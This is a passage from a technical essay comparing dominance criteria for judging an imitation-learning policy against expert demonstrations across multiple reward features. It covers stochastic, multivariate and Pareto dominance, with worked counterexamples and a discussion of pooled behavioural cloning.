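First-order dominance can reject an imitator that most people would choose. In the earlier example, the good driver has costs of (2,2) and the bad one has costs of (10,10), so a random demonstration has a cost of 2 or 10 under any weighting that sums to one. An imitator whose cost is always 3 does not first-order dominate the demonstrations, because half of them have a cost of 2.

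Second-order dominance accepts this imitator. It compares the average shortfall below each threshold:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(t-R_I)_+\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[(t-R_E)_+\big]\quad\text{for every } t,$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise. At $t=-2$, the imitator's rewards of $-3$ fall short by 1, while the demonstrations fall short by 0 or 8, an average of 4. An equivalent test compares the average reward over the worst 10% of runs, the worst 20%, and so on up to all of them. The imitator's average cost is 3 throughout. The demonstrations average 10 over their worst half and 6 overall.

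One policy second-order dominates another when its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function that is increasing and concave, meaning that each extra unit of reward adds no more utility than the one before. Economists use such functions to model people who dislike risk. First-order dominance implies second-order dominance because it requires the same for every increasing function, whether or not it is concave.

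Second-order dominance adds the most to first-order dominance when policies have equal average rewards. The difference between two policies' averages equals the area between their cumulative distribution functions, which give the probability of earning at most each amount. If one policy first-order dominates another and their averages are equal, that area is zero, so the two distributions must be identical. First-order dominance therefore never ranks a policy higher merely for being more predictable. Second-order dominance does, for example by ranking a certain reward of 1.5 above an even chance of 0 or 3.

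A threshold utility is not concave, so replacing first-order dominance with second-order dominance gives up the guarantee for people who want a reward that is good enough. For example, half of the demonstrations satisfy a passenger who accepts only a cost of 2 or less, but the imitator never does because its cost is always 3.

Second-order dominance is easy to check against $n$ demonstrations with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$, because Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra report that only the thresholds $t=r_i$ matter. The condition becomes

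$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_i-R_I)_+\big]\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(r_i-r_j)_+\quad\text{for every } i.$$

The left side is the imitator's average subdominance against demonstration $i$, for a single feature with a slope of 1 and no margin. Minimising subdominance pushes this quantity towards zero, but second-order dominance requires only that it be no larger than the demonstrations' own average subdominance against demonstration $i$.

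### Every weighting at once

With several features, stochastic dominance across all weightings requires $w\cdot f(\xi_I)$ to first-order dominate $w\cdot f(\xi_E)$ for every non-negative $w$, where $\xi_I$ and $\xi_E$ are random trajectories of the imitator and the expert. The outcomes that reach a threshold $t$ under the weighting $w$ form a half-space,

$$H_{w,t}=\{x:\ w\cdot x\ge t\}.$$

With two features, each half-space is everything on or above a line that slopes downwards or runs parallel to an axis. The imitator must be at least as likely as the expert to land in each of these half-spaces.

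Economists have studied this relation with prices in place of weights. In *Multivariate decisions with unknown price vector* (Scarsini and Muliere, 1989), people who care only about money value choose between random bundles of goods without knowing the prices. Mosler and Scarsini (1991), in *Some Theory of Stochastic Dominance*, describe the half-space form and mention its use for comparing random cash flows and bundles of goods.

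The relation sits between the two kinds of Pareto dominance:

- If every trajectory of the imitator Pareto dominates every demonstration, then the imitator's lowest reward is at least the expert's highest under every weighting, and stochastic dominance across all weightings over those demonstrations follows.
- If stochastic dominance holds across all weightings, then so does the inequality between average rewards. Putting all the weight on one feature at a time gives Pareto dominance of averages.

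Stochastic dominance across all weightings gives a guarantee that Pareto dominance of averages does not, covering every threshold and every increasing utility of the weighted reward. This also applies to groups. Suppose each customer has a different weighting and a different threshold. The imitator gives each customer at least as high a chance of being satisfied. The expected number of satisfied customers is the sum of these chances, so it is also at least as high, regardless of how many customers hold each weighting.

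Checking each feature separately is generally not enough, because a mixed weighting also depends on which feature values occur together. Mosler and Scarsini give two conditions under which first-order dominance on each feature implies dominance across all weightings. Either the features are independent of one another for both the imitator and the expert, or they depend on one another in the same way for both, meaning that the two distributions share a copula. An imitator that does not reproduce the expert's dependence between punctuality and comfort meets neither condition.

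There are infinitely many weightings, but a computer may not have to check them all. *Optimization with multivariate stochastic dominance constraints*, by Darinka Dentcheva and Andrzej Ruszczyński, studies optimisation problems in which the decision must produce a random vector that has second-order dominance over a benchmark under every non-negative weighting. Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra prove that if the benchmark has finitely many outcomes, checking a finite list of weightings is enough. The list depends only on the benchmark and the range of weightings allowed.

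For the expert courier, whose trips score (3,0) or (0,3), the weightings to check are the two extremes, (1,0) and (0,1), and (1/2,1/2), where the expert's trips tie, apart from the trivial weighting of zero. The courier who always scores (2,2) passes the second-order test at all three, and so at every weighting in between. The number of weightings to check can grow exponentially with more features and demonstrations, so Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra's algorithm searches for a weighting at which the current solution fails the test, adds the constraint for that weighting and solves again.

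### Every increasing function of the features

Some people's preferences do not fit any weighted sum. A patient may want a treatment only if it is both effective enough and comfortable enough. The outcomes that satisfy this patient form a quadrant with its corner at the two minimum levels, and no half-space matches that quadrant.

Multivariate stochastic dominance covers such preferences by comparing a larger family of sets. An upper set is a set of feature vectors such that if it contains $x$, it also contains every vector that Pareto dominates $x$. The imitator dominates the expert in the multivariate sense if

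$$P\big(f(\xi_I)\in U\big)\ \ge\ P\big(f(\xi_E)\in U\big)\quad\text{for every upper set } U.$$

This is the same as requiring $\mathbb{E}[\varphi(f(\xi_I))]\ge\mathbb{E}[\varphi(f(\xi_E))]$ for every function $\varphi$ that never decreases as a feature increases. The outcomes where $\varphi$ is at least a given value form an upper set. Mosler and Scarsini go from sets to functions by building $\varphi$ out of steps, each of which adds a fixed amount on one upper set. If the inequality holds for every step, it also holds for their sum and for the limit as the steps become finer.

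When the weights $w$ are non-negative, raising a feature never lowers $w\cdot x$, so every half-space $w\cdot x \ge c$ is an upper set. Multivariate dominance therefore implies stochastic dominance across all weightings. The converse fails with two or more features because upper sets can have corners and dents that half-spaces lack.

Rescaling a feature with any increasing function, such as replacing a distance with its square, also preserves multivariate dominance, because the upper sets stay the same. It may not preserve dominance across all weightings, because a straight line on one scale can be a curve on another, so the half-spaces may change.

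### Strassen's theorem

Multivariate dominance has another equivalent form, which connects it to Pareto dominance. A coupling pairs the imitator's outcomes with the expert's while leaving each distribution as it was. Strassen's theorem states that multivariate dominance holds if and only if there is a coupling $(\hat X,\hat Y)$ of the imitator's and the expert's feature vectors with

$$P\big(\hat X_k\ge\hat Y_k\ \text{for every feature } k\big)=1.$$

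That is, one can pair the outcomes so that the imitator's outcome Pareto dominates the other in every pair. Mosler and Scarsini give this as one case of a broader theorem, which they trace to Volker Strassen's 1965 work and to later authors.

One direction is simple. If $\hat X$ dominates $\hat Y$ in every pair, then $\varphi(\hat X)\ge\varphi(\hat Y)$ for every increasing $\varphi$, and averaging preserves the inequality.

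Conversely, if the expert and the imitator each have $n$ equally likely trajectories, multivariate dominance implies that each demonstration can be matched with its own imitator trajectory that dominates it. This follows from Hall's marriage theorem, which guarantees such a matching if, for every group of $m$ demonstrations, at least $m$ imitator trajectories dominate one or more members of the group. The feature vectors that dominate at least one member of a group form an upper set. This set contains the group itself, so the expert lands in it with probability at least $m/n$. By multivariate dominance, the imitator's probability is at least as high, so at least $m$ of its $n$ trajectories are in the set, as Hall's theorem requires.

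The theorem explains why the percentile of the courier that saves three minutes is not higher. Random pairing gives a dominance rate of 75%, but pairing red lights with red and green with green raises it to 100%. Pareto dominance over every demonstration requires all possible pairs to be in the right order, while multivariate dominance requires only one pairing in which every pair is in the right order.

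The pairing need not match trips made under the same conditions. In this example, paired trips share the same traffic lights, but the theorem would also apply if the imitator did better than the expert at green lights and worse at red ones, provided its overall distribution still met the dominance condition. Stochastic dominance therefore does not guarantee that a particular passenger gets a better trip than the expert would have given them that day.

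Dominance across all weightings means that, for each weighting, some coupling puts the weighted rewards in order, and the coupling can differ between weightings. This is weaker than multivariate dominance, which requires a single coupling that works for all weightings.

### Computing dominance with optimal transport

Finding a suitable coupling is an optimal transport problem. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible, given a cost for each pair of points. To test dominance, choose a cost that is zero when the imitator's outcome $x$ dominates the expert's outcome $y$ and positive otherwise. Rioux and colleagues build such costs as

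$$c(x,y)=\sum_k h(y_k-x_k),$$

where $h(z)$ is zero for $z\le 0$ and positive for $z>0$. The lowest achievable average cost is zero exactly when multivariate dominance holds.

If $h$ is the hinge $[z]_+$, this cost is the sum form of subdominance with slopes of 1 and no margin. Ziebart and colleagues compare the imitator with all the demonstrations and average the results, while optimal transport averages over the best pairing. For finite lists of outcomes, finding that pairing is a linear program.

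Rioux and colleagues also use the cost to measure near-dominance. They divide it by a similar cost that counts gaps in both directions, which gives a violation ratio between 0 and 1. With one feature and a squared hinge, a ratio of 0 means the imitator dominates and 1 means the expert does. If the expert always lands 5 metres from the pad and the imitator lands equally often at 0 and 10 metres, the imitator is 5 metres better at half the quantiles and 5 metres worse at the other half, so the ratio is 1/2.

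With many features, estimates of the transport cost from samples generally converge slowly. Rioux and colleagues therefore add a penalty that smooths the coupling. This makes the cost easier to estimate and compute, but the result only approximates exact dominance. They applied the method to an existing dataset of answers from 12 language models, with each answer scored on nine metrics. Their ranking agreed better with ChatGPT's judgements of the same answers than the rankings from two methods that first merged the metrics into one number. This supports keeping the metrics separate, but ChatGPT was only a stand-in for human judges.

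### Dominance in multi-objective reinforcement learning

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning turned to stochastic dominance because the utility of an average outcome can differ from the average utility of single outcomes. Hayes and colleagues point out that when single outcomes matter and the user's utility function is still unknown, the learner has to keep the whole distribution of outcomes, because the averages alone are not enough to determine which policy the user would prefer.

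Hayes and colleagues define a relation for this purpose, which they call ESR dominance, after "expected scalarised returns", their term for average utility. They give three versions and treat them as equivalent. Leaving aside the clauses that make each one strict, a policy dominates another if:

- for every increasing utility $u$ and every vector $v$, its outcome is at least as likely to have a utility above $u(v)$;
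- for every vector $v$, its outcome is at least as likely to Pareto dominate $v$;
- for every vector $v$, its outcome is at most as likely to be no higher than $v$ on every feature.

With one feature, the three versions of dominance coincide. With two, they differ, as a pair of distributions in *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) shows. Policy A scores (2,4) with probability 2/3 and (4,2) with probability 1/3. Policy B scores (2,2), (2,4) or (4,4), each with probability 1/3. A dominates B under the last version, which compares joint cumulative distribution functions. But B reaches (4,4) a third of the time and A never does, so A does not dominate B under the other two. The paper shows that a user whose utility is close to the product of the features prefers B, with an average utility of about 9.74 against 8.55 for A.

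The same pair shows that dominance in the joint cumulative distribution does not imply first-order dominance across all weightings. Under the weighting (1/2,1/2), A always earns 3 and B earns 2, 3 or 4, so someone who needs a reward of 4 should choose B.

What the joint version does guarantee is narrower. Hayes and colleagues prove that, for two features, it implies at least as high an average utility for increasing functions with

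$$\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}\le 0,$$

meaning that more of one feature never makes the other more valuable. Economists call such a person multivariate risk-averse. Given an even chance of improving either punctuality or comfort, and an even chance of improving both or neither, this person takes the former and avoids the worst outcome. A concave utility of a weighted sum satisfies the condition, so for two features the joint version does imply second-order dominance across all weightings.

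Röpke and colleagues strengthen the joint version slightly by also requiring strict first-order dominance on at least one feature by itself. The policies that no other policy distributionally dominates in this sense form the distributional undominated set. The Pareto front of averages consists of the policies whose averages no other policy strictly Pareto dominates. The distributional undominated set contains this front, because a policy that distributionally dominates another also strictly Pareto dominates it on averages.

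Policies outside the Pareto front can give some users higher average utility than any policy on it. In one randomly generated problem, Röpke and colleagues considered one user who values the product of two features and another who values only the lower of the two. The best policies on the front gave these users average utilities of 34.87 and 5.37, while a policy outside it gave them 49.59 and 6.49.

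However, neither user is multivariate risk-averse, since a higher score on one feature makes the other more valuable to both of them. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the set includes each user's best policy. If A scored 0.1 more on both features in every outcome, it would distributionally dominate B, and B would drop out of the set, but a user who multiplies the features would still prefer B, at 9.33 against 8.61 for A.

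### A partial order with no best policy

Stricter criteria for dominance leave more undominated policies for someone to choose among. In Röpke and colleagues' smallest random problems, the distributional undominated set had 13 policies on average, and about 40% of them were on the Pareto front. In the largest problems, the set had 639 policies on average, and about 3% of them were on the front.

The main objection to stochastic dominance as a goal for learning is that it is only a partial order, which makes it unsuitable as a general criterion of optimality, as Cen, Mei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Expectations*. Even with one reward, two policies are unranked if each is more likely than the other to reach some threshold. When dominance must hold across all weightings, a reversal at one threshold under one weighting is enough to leave them unranked.

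The objection is weaker when the aim is to certify one imitator against one expert, because that takes only one comparison. It matters more during training, when the learner must choose between candidates. One solution is to maximise average reward among the policies that dominate the expert. Cen and colleagues object that this cannot separate two such policies with the same average, even if one dominates the other. This problem can arise with second-order dominance but not with first-order dominance, because a policy that first-order dominates another with the same average must have the same reward distribution.

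Their alternative is to measure how far one policy is from dominating another. Let $F_1(X;\eta)$ be the probability that a reward $X$ is at most $\eta$, and $F_2(X;\eta)$ its average shortfall below $\eta$. For dominance of order $k$, they define

$$\Omega(X,Y)=\max_{\eta\in[a,b]}\big[F_k(X;\eta)-F_k(Y;\eta)\big],$$

which is the largest amount by which $X$ is worse than $Y$ at any threshold between $a$ and $b$. This number exists for any pair. It is at most zero exactly when $X$ dominates $Y$ over that range, and negative when $X$ is better at every threshold in it.

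Cen and colleagues' algorithm starts with some policy and looks for another that improves on it by a set margin at every threshold. It repeats the search from each new policy until it finds no further improvement. Each round lowers the whole curve $F_k$ by at least roughly that margin, so the search must end. They also prove that an undominated policy exists if the set of candidates is compact and $F_k$ varies continuously across it.

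The second-order version was tested on a simulated walk beside a cliff, where the agent sometimes slips in a random direction. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling. The second-order policy had almost the same average return as a policy trained for average reward (0.484 versus 0.479), but it had a smaller average shortfall and fell less often.

This makes stochastic dominance usable for training, but it still does not rank every pair of policies. For example, the drivers' demonstrations have a cost of 2 or 10, while the imitator's cost is always 3. In first-order terms, each is worse than the other by a maximum of 0.5, so $\Omega$ provides no basis for preferring either. The algorithm can stop at any of many undominated policies, depending on where it starts. It can also stop at a dominated policy if every policy that dominates it ties with it at some threshold in the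 range. The method handles only one reward, so extending it to all weightings would require a search for the worst weighting as well as the worst threshold.

Another way to rank more pairs is to exclude extreme preferences. *Multivariate Almost Stochastic Dominance* (Müller, Scarsini and colleagues, 2025) puts bounds on marginal utilities, the value a person places on a little more of each feature. One policy then has to do at least as well as the other under fewer utility functions, so more pairs become comparable, but the guarantee no longer covers people whose preferences fall outside the bounds.

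## Counterexamples that separate the criteria

Almost stochastic dominance loosens a criterion by leaving out some preferences. Another way to loosen one is to compare the policies in less detail, for example one feature at a time or only on averages. This gives five criteria, listed here from strictest to loosest:

1. Pareto dominance over every demonstration: every trajectory the imitator can produce is at least as good as every demonstration on every feature.
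2. Multivariate stochastic dominance: the imitator has at least as high an expected value under every increasing function of the features.
3. Stochastic dominance across all weightings: under each weighting, the imitator's reward is at least as likely as the expert's to reach any threshold.
4. Dominance of each feature's own distribution: on each feature by itself, the imitator is at least as likely as the expert to reach any level.
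5. Pareto dominance of averages: the imitator's average is at least as high on every feature.

Each criterion implies the one below it. If every imitator trajectory dominates every demonstration, then any pairing of the two can serve as the coupling in Strassen's theorem, so multivariate dominance holds. Dominance across all weightings follows from this because half-spaces are upper sets. Putting all the weight on one feature then gives dominance for that feature's distribution, which implies an average at least as high.

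Some of the criteria coincide in special cases. If the imitator and the expert each have only one possible trajectory, all five reduce to comparing two vectors. With a single feature, the middle three are the same. These three also coincide if the imitator and the expert share a copula. We can then draw one percentile rank per feature from that copula and read off both policies' values at those ranks. If the imitator dominates on each feature's own distribution, its value is at least as high on every feature in every draw, so the draws form the required coupling. Mosler and Scarsini prove this result for every increasing function, not only for weighted rewards.

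Examples that separate the criteria must therefore involve randomness, and in those that separate the middle three, the dependence between features must also differ between the two policies. In the examples below, when a policy has two possible outcomes, each has probability 1/2, and we know the expert's distribution exactly.

### An exact copy of the expert

Suppose the learned courier copies the expert's mix of (3,0) and (0,3) trips. Each trip can be paired with an identical demonstration, so multivariate stochastic dominance holds, as a tie. But each trip dominates only the half of the demonstrations that are identical to it, which is a superhuman percentile of 50% in the terms of Ziebart and colleagues.

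Improving the copy may not change this. If we add $a$ to both features on every trip, the trips score $(3+a,\,a)$ and $(a,\,3+a)$. A trip of the first kind dominates a $(0,3)$ demonstration only when $a\ge 3$. At $a=2.9$, the courier is 2.9 ahead at every quantile of both features, but each trip still dominates only half the demonstrations. At $a=3$, each trip dominates all of them.

The stricter criterion is worth requiring if each demonstration is the service that a particular customer received and expects again, because a (3,0) trip would not satisfy a customer who had a smooth (0,3) ride and cares only about comfort. A new customer is no worse off without it, since the copy gives the same chance of each kind of trip as the expert.

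### A user who needs both features at once

Now suppose the imitator's outcomes are (3,0) and (0,3), and the expert's are (1,1) and (0,0). With weight $w$ on the first feature and $1-w$ on the second, the imitator earns $3w$ or $3(1-w)$. The larger of these is at least 1.5 and the smaller is at least 0. The expert earns 1 or 0. The imitator therefore first-order dominates the expert under every weighting, and it averages 1.5 on each feature, compared with the expert's 0.5.

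But a user who values only the worse of the two features gets 0 from the imitator every time and an average of 1/2 from the expert. Raising the 3s to 1,000 would not help this user. The imitator therefore does not meet the criterion of multivariate dominance, which requires it to do at least as well as the expert on average under every increasing function, including the minimum.

For example, suppose the features are the numbers of left and right shoes in a box. The imitator delivers three left shoes or three right shoes, while the expert delivers one pair or nothing. Someone who plans to sell the shoes, like the decision makers in Scarsini and Muliere, should choose the imitator whatever the prices, but someone who wants to wear them should choose the expert.

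No weighting can reveal the problem, because the midpoint of the imitator's two outcomes, (1.5,1.5), dominates (1,1). Any half-space defined by non-negative weights that contains (1,1) must also contain that midpoint, and so at least one of the imitator's outcomes. The problem appears in the quadrant where both features are at least 1, which the expert reaches half the time and the imitator never does. The example works whenever the imitator's high score is at least 2, since the midpoint then dominates (1,1).

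Each weighting has a suitable coupling, but no single coupling works for all of them. When $w$ is above 2/3, only the (3,0) outcome earns at least 1, so (1,1) has to be paired with (3,0). When $w$ is below 1/3, (1,1) has to be paired with (0,3) instead.

### Features that match one at a time

Suppose the imitator's outcomes are (0,1) and (1,0), and the expert's are (0,0) and (1,1). On each feature, both policies score 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so they tie when compared one feature at a time. But the imitator's two scores always add up to 1, while the expert's add up to 0 or 2. If a customer weights the features equally and needs a total of 2, the expert satisfies them half the time and the imitator never does.

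The example still works without the tie on each feature. If we add 0.1 to all of the imitator's scores, it is strictly better on both features, but its total is always 1.2, so that customer still never gets a 2. The expert does not dominate the original imitator either, because a customer who needs a total of 1 always gets it from the imitator but only half the time from the expert.

Mosler and Scarsini use pairs of lotteries with this structure to define multivariate risk aversion, and stress that it does not depend on whether a utility function is concave. Two users show the difference:

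- A user who values the worse of the two features has a concave utility, but prefers the expert, by an average of 1/2 to 0.
- A user who values the better of the two features has a convex utility, but prefers the imitator, by 1 to 1/2.

In this example the imitator does have second-order dominance under every weighting. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the imitator earns $w$ or $1-w$ and the expert earns 0 or 1, so both average 1/2 and the imitator's reward is never more spread out. If the two policies swap places, the imitator also loses second-order dominance. An imitator that produces (0,0) and (1,1) still matches an expert that produces (0,1) and (1,0) on each feature, but with equal weights the expert always earns 1/2 while the imitator earns either 0 or 1. Matching each feature's distribution therefore guarantees neither first-order nor second-order dominance of the weighted reward.

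A company could easily overlook this failure if it charted punctuality and comfort separately, because the two couriers would look identical. To see the difference, it would need to record which scores occurred on the same trip. Müller and colleagues point out that the joint distribution of several attributes can be extremely hard to assess, which makes it tempting to compare one feature at a time.

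### Higher averages and no excellent trips

A courier who scores (1.6, 1.6) on every trip beats the original expert's averages of (1.5, 1.5). In Syed and Schapire's game, this would count as a guaranteed gain of 0.1 in average reward under every weighting. But a user who cares only about punctuality would lose the score of 3 that the expert achieved on half of all trips.

The expert's best reward is the larger of $3w$ and $3(1-w)$. The steady courier first-order dominates the expert only if 1.6 is at least that much, which requires $w$ to lie between about 0.47 and 0.53. Outside that range, the expert is more likely than the courier to exceed some reward threshold. A courier with the same score on every trip would need at least (3,3) to dominate the expert at every weighting.

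Farajzadeh and colleagues criticise imitation that matches or exceeds the expert only in expectation, because it does not preserve qualitatively distinct demonstrations. The steady courier is an extreme case, since it never makes either kind of trip the expert makes. A risk-averse user would still be happy with it, because it second-order dominates the expert under every weighting. Only users who value an excellent trip enough to accept a bad one have grounds to object.

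A policy can also have higher averages while adding new bad outcomes. Röpke and colleagues describe a patient choosing between a treatment that gives (1,0) or (0,1) with equal probability and one that always gives (0.45,0.45). The first treatment has the higher average on each feature, at 0.5. But unlike the (1.6,1.6) courier, it does not second-order dominate the alternative under every weighting, because a patient who cares about only one feature gets 0 half the time instead of a certain 0.45.

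### Merging the users before comparing

It is easy to replace stochastic dominance across all weightings by accident with a test on rewards that merge the weightings together.

Suppose half the customers care only about punctuality, with weighting (1,0), and half only about comfort, with weighting (0,1). The learned courier scores (3,0) on every trip. The chances of a reward of 3 are as follows.

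| Customer | Expert | Learned courier |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about punctuality | 50% | 100% |
| Cares only about comfort | 50% | 0% |
| Drawn at random from both groups | 50% | 50% |

All other rewards are 0, so the two couriers have identical reward distributions for a randomly drawn customer. They therefore tie in a test on the merged rewards, even though half the customers now get nothing. Averaging the weightings also produces a tie, because both couriers earn 1.5 on every trip under (1/2,1/2).

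The merged test checks only the average of the two customers' probabilities:

$$\frac12\sum_{w} P\big(w\cdot f(\xi_I)\ge t\big)\ \ge\ \frac12\sum_{w} P\big(w\cdot f(\xi_E)\ge t\big)\quad\text{for every } t,$$

where $w$ is (1,0) or (0,1). A gain for one customer can cancel a loss for the other. Passing this test does not imply even Pareto dominance of averages, since (3,0) does not dominate (1.5,1.5). Conversely, the (1.6,1.6) courier dominates on averages but fails the merged test at a threshold of 3.

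If all customers have the same threshold, the merged test shows that the imitator satisfies at least as many customers in total as the expert. That may be enough for a company that cares only about the total, but the test cannot rule out that some group of customers is worse off.

Something similar happened in the 2026 experiment by Farajzadeh and colleagues with two people who judge a simulated robot's routes. A policy trained on a weighted combination of their rewards raised the first person's average reward by 0.843 standard deviations and lowered the second's by 0.404. A method that required improvement for each person raised their average rewards by 0.620 and 0.438 standard deviations, respectively. Combining the rewards may not explain the whole loss, because the first policy also improved less than the second method's policy on an equal mixture of the two rewards (0.549 against 1.090).

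### Pooling data from experts with different aims

Demonstrations, like rewards, can be merged. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, chooses the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. If the dataset pools recordings from several experts, the cloned policy takes each action in a given state about as often as the experts did collectively.

Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, prove that this can produce a policy that is worse than another on every feature, even with unlimited data from experts who are each on the Pareto front of averages. Let $\mu_i(\pi)$ be the policy's average total on feature $i$, with each step counting $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. Their theorem states that there is a decision problem in which some policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

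$$\mu_i(\pi^*)\ \ge\ \mu_i(\pi_{\text{pool}})+\frac{1}{3(1-\gamma)}\quad\text{for every feature } i.$$

The proof needs only one state and three actions:

| Action | Features per step | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 0) | The first expert, always |
| $a_2$ | (0, 1) | The second expert, always |
| $a_3$ | (5/6, 5/6) | Neither expert |

With equal amounts of data from both experts, the cloned policy chooses $a_1$ or $a_2$ with equal probability at every step and averages (1/2,1/2) per step. Always taking $a_3$ gives 1/3 more per step on both features. Summing the discounted steps multiplies this gap by $1/(1-\gamma)$, so for $\gamma=0.9$ the cloned policy totals 5 on each feature and always taking $a_3$ totals 8.33. Neither expert is Pareto-dominated, because no policy can match either one's total of 10 on its favoured feature without giving up the other feature entirely.

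The pooled policy averages (5,5), the same as the experts' data as a whole. The theorem shows that a policy can match its demonstrations on average and still be dominated by a policy that nobody demonstrated. Cloning cannot discover $a_3$ from these data, with or without pooling, but separate cloning does recover two policies that are each on the Pareto front.

Repetition makes the pooled policy worse for anyone who cares about single runs. Each expert's run totals (10,0) or (0,10), but a run of the pooled policy mixes the two actions. Its total on either feature averages 5 with a standard deviation of about 1.15, so it almost never comes close to 10. A user who wants only one feature would have got 10 from half of the demonstrations. The pooled policy matches the demonstrations' averages but fails dominance on each feature's own distribution. Tossing the coin once per run and following one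 expert throughout would reproduce the whole distribution, although always taking $a_3$ would still have higher averages.

Pooling is harmless if both experts are optimal under a single weighting that is positive on every feature. Any mixture of their actions is then also optimal under that weighting, so no policy strictly dominates it on averages. The pooling error arises in the example because the experts' aims differ too much for such a weighting to exist. Actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ tie only under equal weights, where each earns 1/2 and $a_3$ earns 5/6.

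A mixture of policies can dominate a policy that none of its components dominates. In an example from Röpke and colleagues, one policy always scores (1,5), another always scores (5,1), and a third scores (1,3) or (3,1) with equal probability. Neither of the first two dominates the third, whose averages are (2,2). But an equal mixture of the first two does, even in the multivariate sense, because (1,5) can be paired with (1,3) and (5,1) with (3,1).

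### Pooling in simulated tasks

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues tested pooled cloning on three small simulated tasks, each with two experts who pursued different features. They scaled the features to comparable ranges and measured how far some policy on the Pareto front could beat the learned policy on every feature at once. Averaged over 100 trials, this gap did not close in any task as the data grew, but it did close when they cloned each expert separately.

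In one task, the learner steers a submarine towards treasures, and the more valuable ones take longer to reach. One expert sought treasure and the other speed. The pooled policy acted at random in every state where the experts disagreed. The nearest policy on the Pareto front acted at random in only one state, where it chose between two neighbouring treasures.

Another task is a Y-shaped maze with gold at the end of one branch and a gem at the end of the other. Every step in the stem has a 10% chance of ending the run with nothing. Both experts walk straight up the stem, then take different branches. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues attribute the pooled policy's failure to dithering at the fork, where it keeps incurring the 10% risk. The loss in this maze comes from choosing at random repeatedly. For a run that starts at the foot of the stem, a single random choice between the experts would not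 lower the chance of reaching a prize, since that chance is the same for both.

Their remedy is to train one policy per expert. Each policy learns from that expert's own data plus everyone's data from states where no two experts have acted differently. If $S$ states are shared, meaning that all the experts act alike there, and $D$ are disputed, the average gap to the Pareto front for expert $\ell$ is at most

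$$\frac{1}{e(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\frac{C_\ell\,S}{N}+\frac{D}{N_\ell}\right),$$

where $e\approx 2.718$, $N$ is the total number of recorded actions and $N_\ell$ is the number from expert $\ell$. $C_\ell$ is the largest ratio between how often expert $\ell$ visits a state and how often that state appears in the pooled data. Data from the other experts help with the shared states but not with the disputed ones. If the others never visit some of the shared states that expert $\ell$ visits, $C_\ell$ rises to $N/N_\ell$ and the bound gives no advantage over separate cloning.

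With little data, the method can misclassify a state where the experts disagree as one where they agree. Given five trajectories per expert in the submarine task, it copied some of the treasure-seeker's actions into the policy for the expert who wanted speed, and sent the submarine away from the nearest treasure. With 50 trajectories per expert, the data contained most of the missing disagreements and the error almost disappeared.

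The method can also work without labels showing which expert produced which trajectory. It finds the states with conflicting actions and links the actions that occur in the same trajectory, since these must come from the same expert. With three or more experts, the guarantee requires all of them to take different actions in every state with conflicting actions.

These guarantees concern only averages, and they assume that each expert is on the Pareto front, which is a strong assumption about human demonstrators. A policy on the front can also be worse than the pooled demonstrations on at least one feature. For example, the courier who always scores (3,0) may well be on the front but gives the comfort-loving customer nothing.

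### What each criterion certifies

The first five rows are ordered from the strictest criterion to the loosest. The last two rows list properties that are not part of that order but are easy to confuse with it.

| Criterion | What it certifies | What it does not certify |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto dominance over every demonstration | Every run is at least as good as every demonstration under any increasing function of the features. By the argument of Shah and colleagues, it is acceptable to every demonstrator who accepted their own run. | That any policy can achieve it. Even an exact copy of the expert can fail. |
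| Multivariate stochastic dominance | At least as high an average utility for every user who prefers more of each feature | That a particular run is as good as a particular demonstration |
| Stochastic dominance across all weightings | For every weighting, at least as high a chance of reaching any reward | That users who need several features at once do as well |
| Dominance of each feature's own distribution | For every feature, at least as high a chance of reaching any level | That rewards combining several features are as good |
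| Pareto dominance of averages | At least as high an average reward under every weighting | That any threshold is as likely to be reached, or that curved utilities are as high |
| Dominance of rewards merged over users | At least as many satisfied users in total, if all have the same threshold | That each user does as well |
| Being on the Pareto front of averages | No other policy has averages at least as high on every feature and higher on one | That the policy is at least as good as the expert on every feature |

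## When the features or the range of weightings are wrong

These guarantees cover only people who care about nothing beyond the listed features and whose weighting lies in the allowed range. So far that range has been all non-negative weightings, which assumes that more of a feature is never bad. The guarantees change if the signs of the weights are uncertain, the range is narrower, or the list omits something people care about.

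### Unknown signs

Suppose the designer doesn't know whether more of any feature is good or bad, so every weight may be positive or negative. The range then contains $-w$ whenever it contains $w$, and the imitator's average reward can be at least as high as the expert's under both weightings only if their average rewards are equal. Putting all the weight on one feature at a time shows that the imitator and the expert must also have the same average for every feature, so Pareto dominance of averages is equivalent to feature matching.

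Stochastic dominance is even more restrictive when it must hold under both $w$ and $-w$. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the feature vectors of a random imitator trajectory and a random demonstration. First-order dominance under $w$ means that $w\cdot X$ is at least as likely as $w\cdot Y$ to reach any threshold. Dominance under $-w$ means that $w\cdot X$ is also at least as likely as $w\cdot Y$ to stay at or below any threshold. Both can hold only if $w\cdot X$ and $w\cdot Y$ have the same distribution.

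The Cramér–Wold theorem of 1936 completes the argument. If $w\cdot X$ and $w\cdot Y$ have the same distribution for every $w$, then $X$ and $Y$ have the same joint distribution. The proof uses the characteristic function,

$$\phi_X(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,i\,w\cdot X}\big],$$

which determines the distribution of $X$ completely. As Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford (2022), in *A Cramér–Wold Theorem for Elliptical Distributions*, point out, its value at $w$ depends only on the distribution of $w\cdot X$. So $\phi_X$ and $\phi_Y$ agree at every $w$, and the distributions are the same.

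The expert courier's trips score (3,0) or (0,3). A learned courier that always scores (1.5,1.5) still passes the test on averages, but only an even mix of (3,0) and (0,3) passes the first-order test.

Second-order dominance allows slightly more improvement on the expert. Under any weighting, positive or negative, the (1.5,1.5) courier earns the expert's average reward with certainty, so every risk-averse person likes it at least as much as the expert. When the signs of the weights are unknown, an imitator can therefore have a less variable reward than the expert, but not a higher average.

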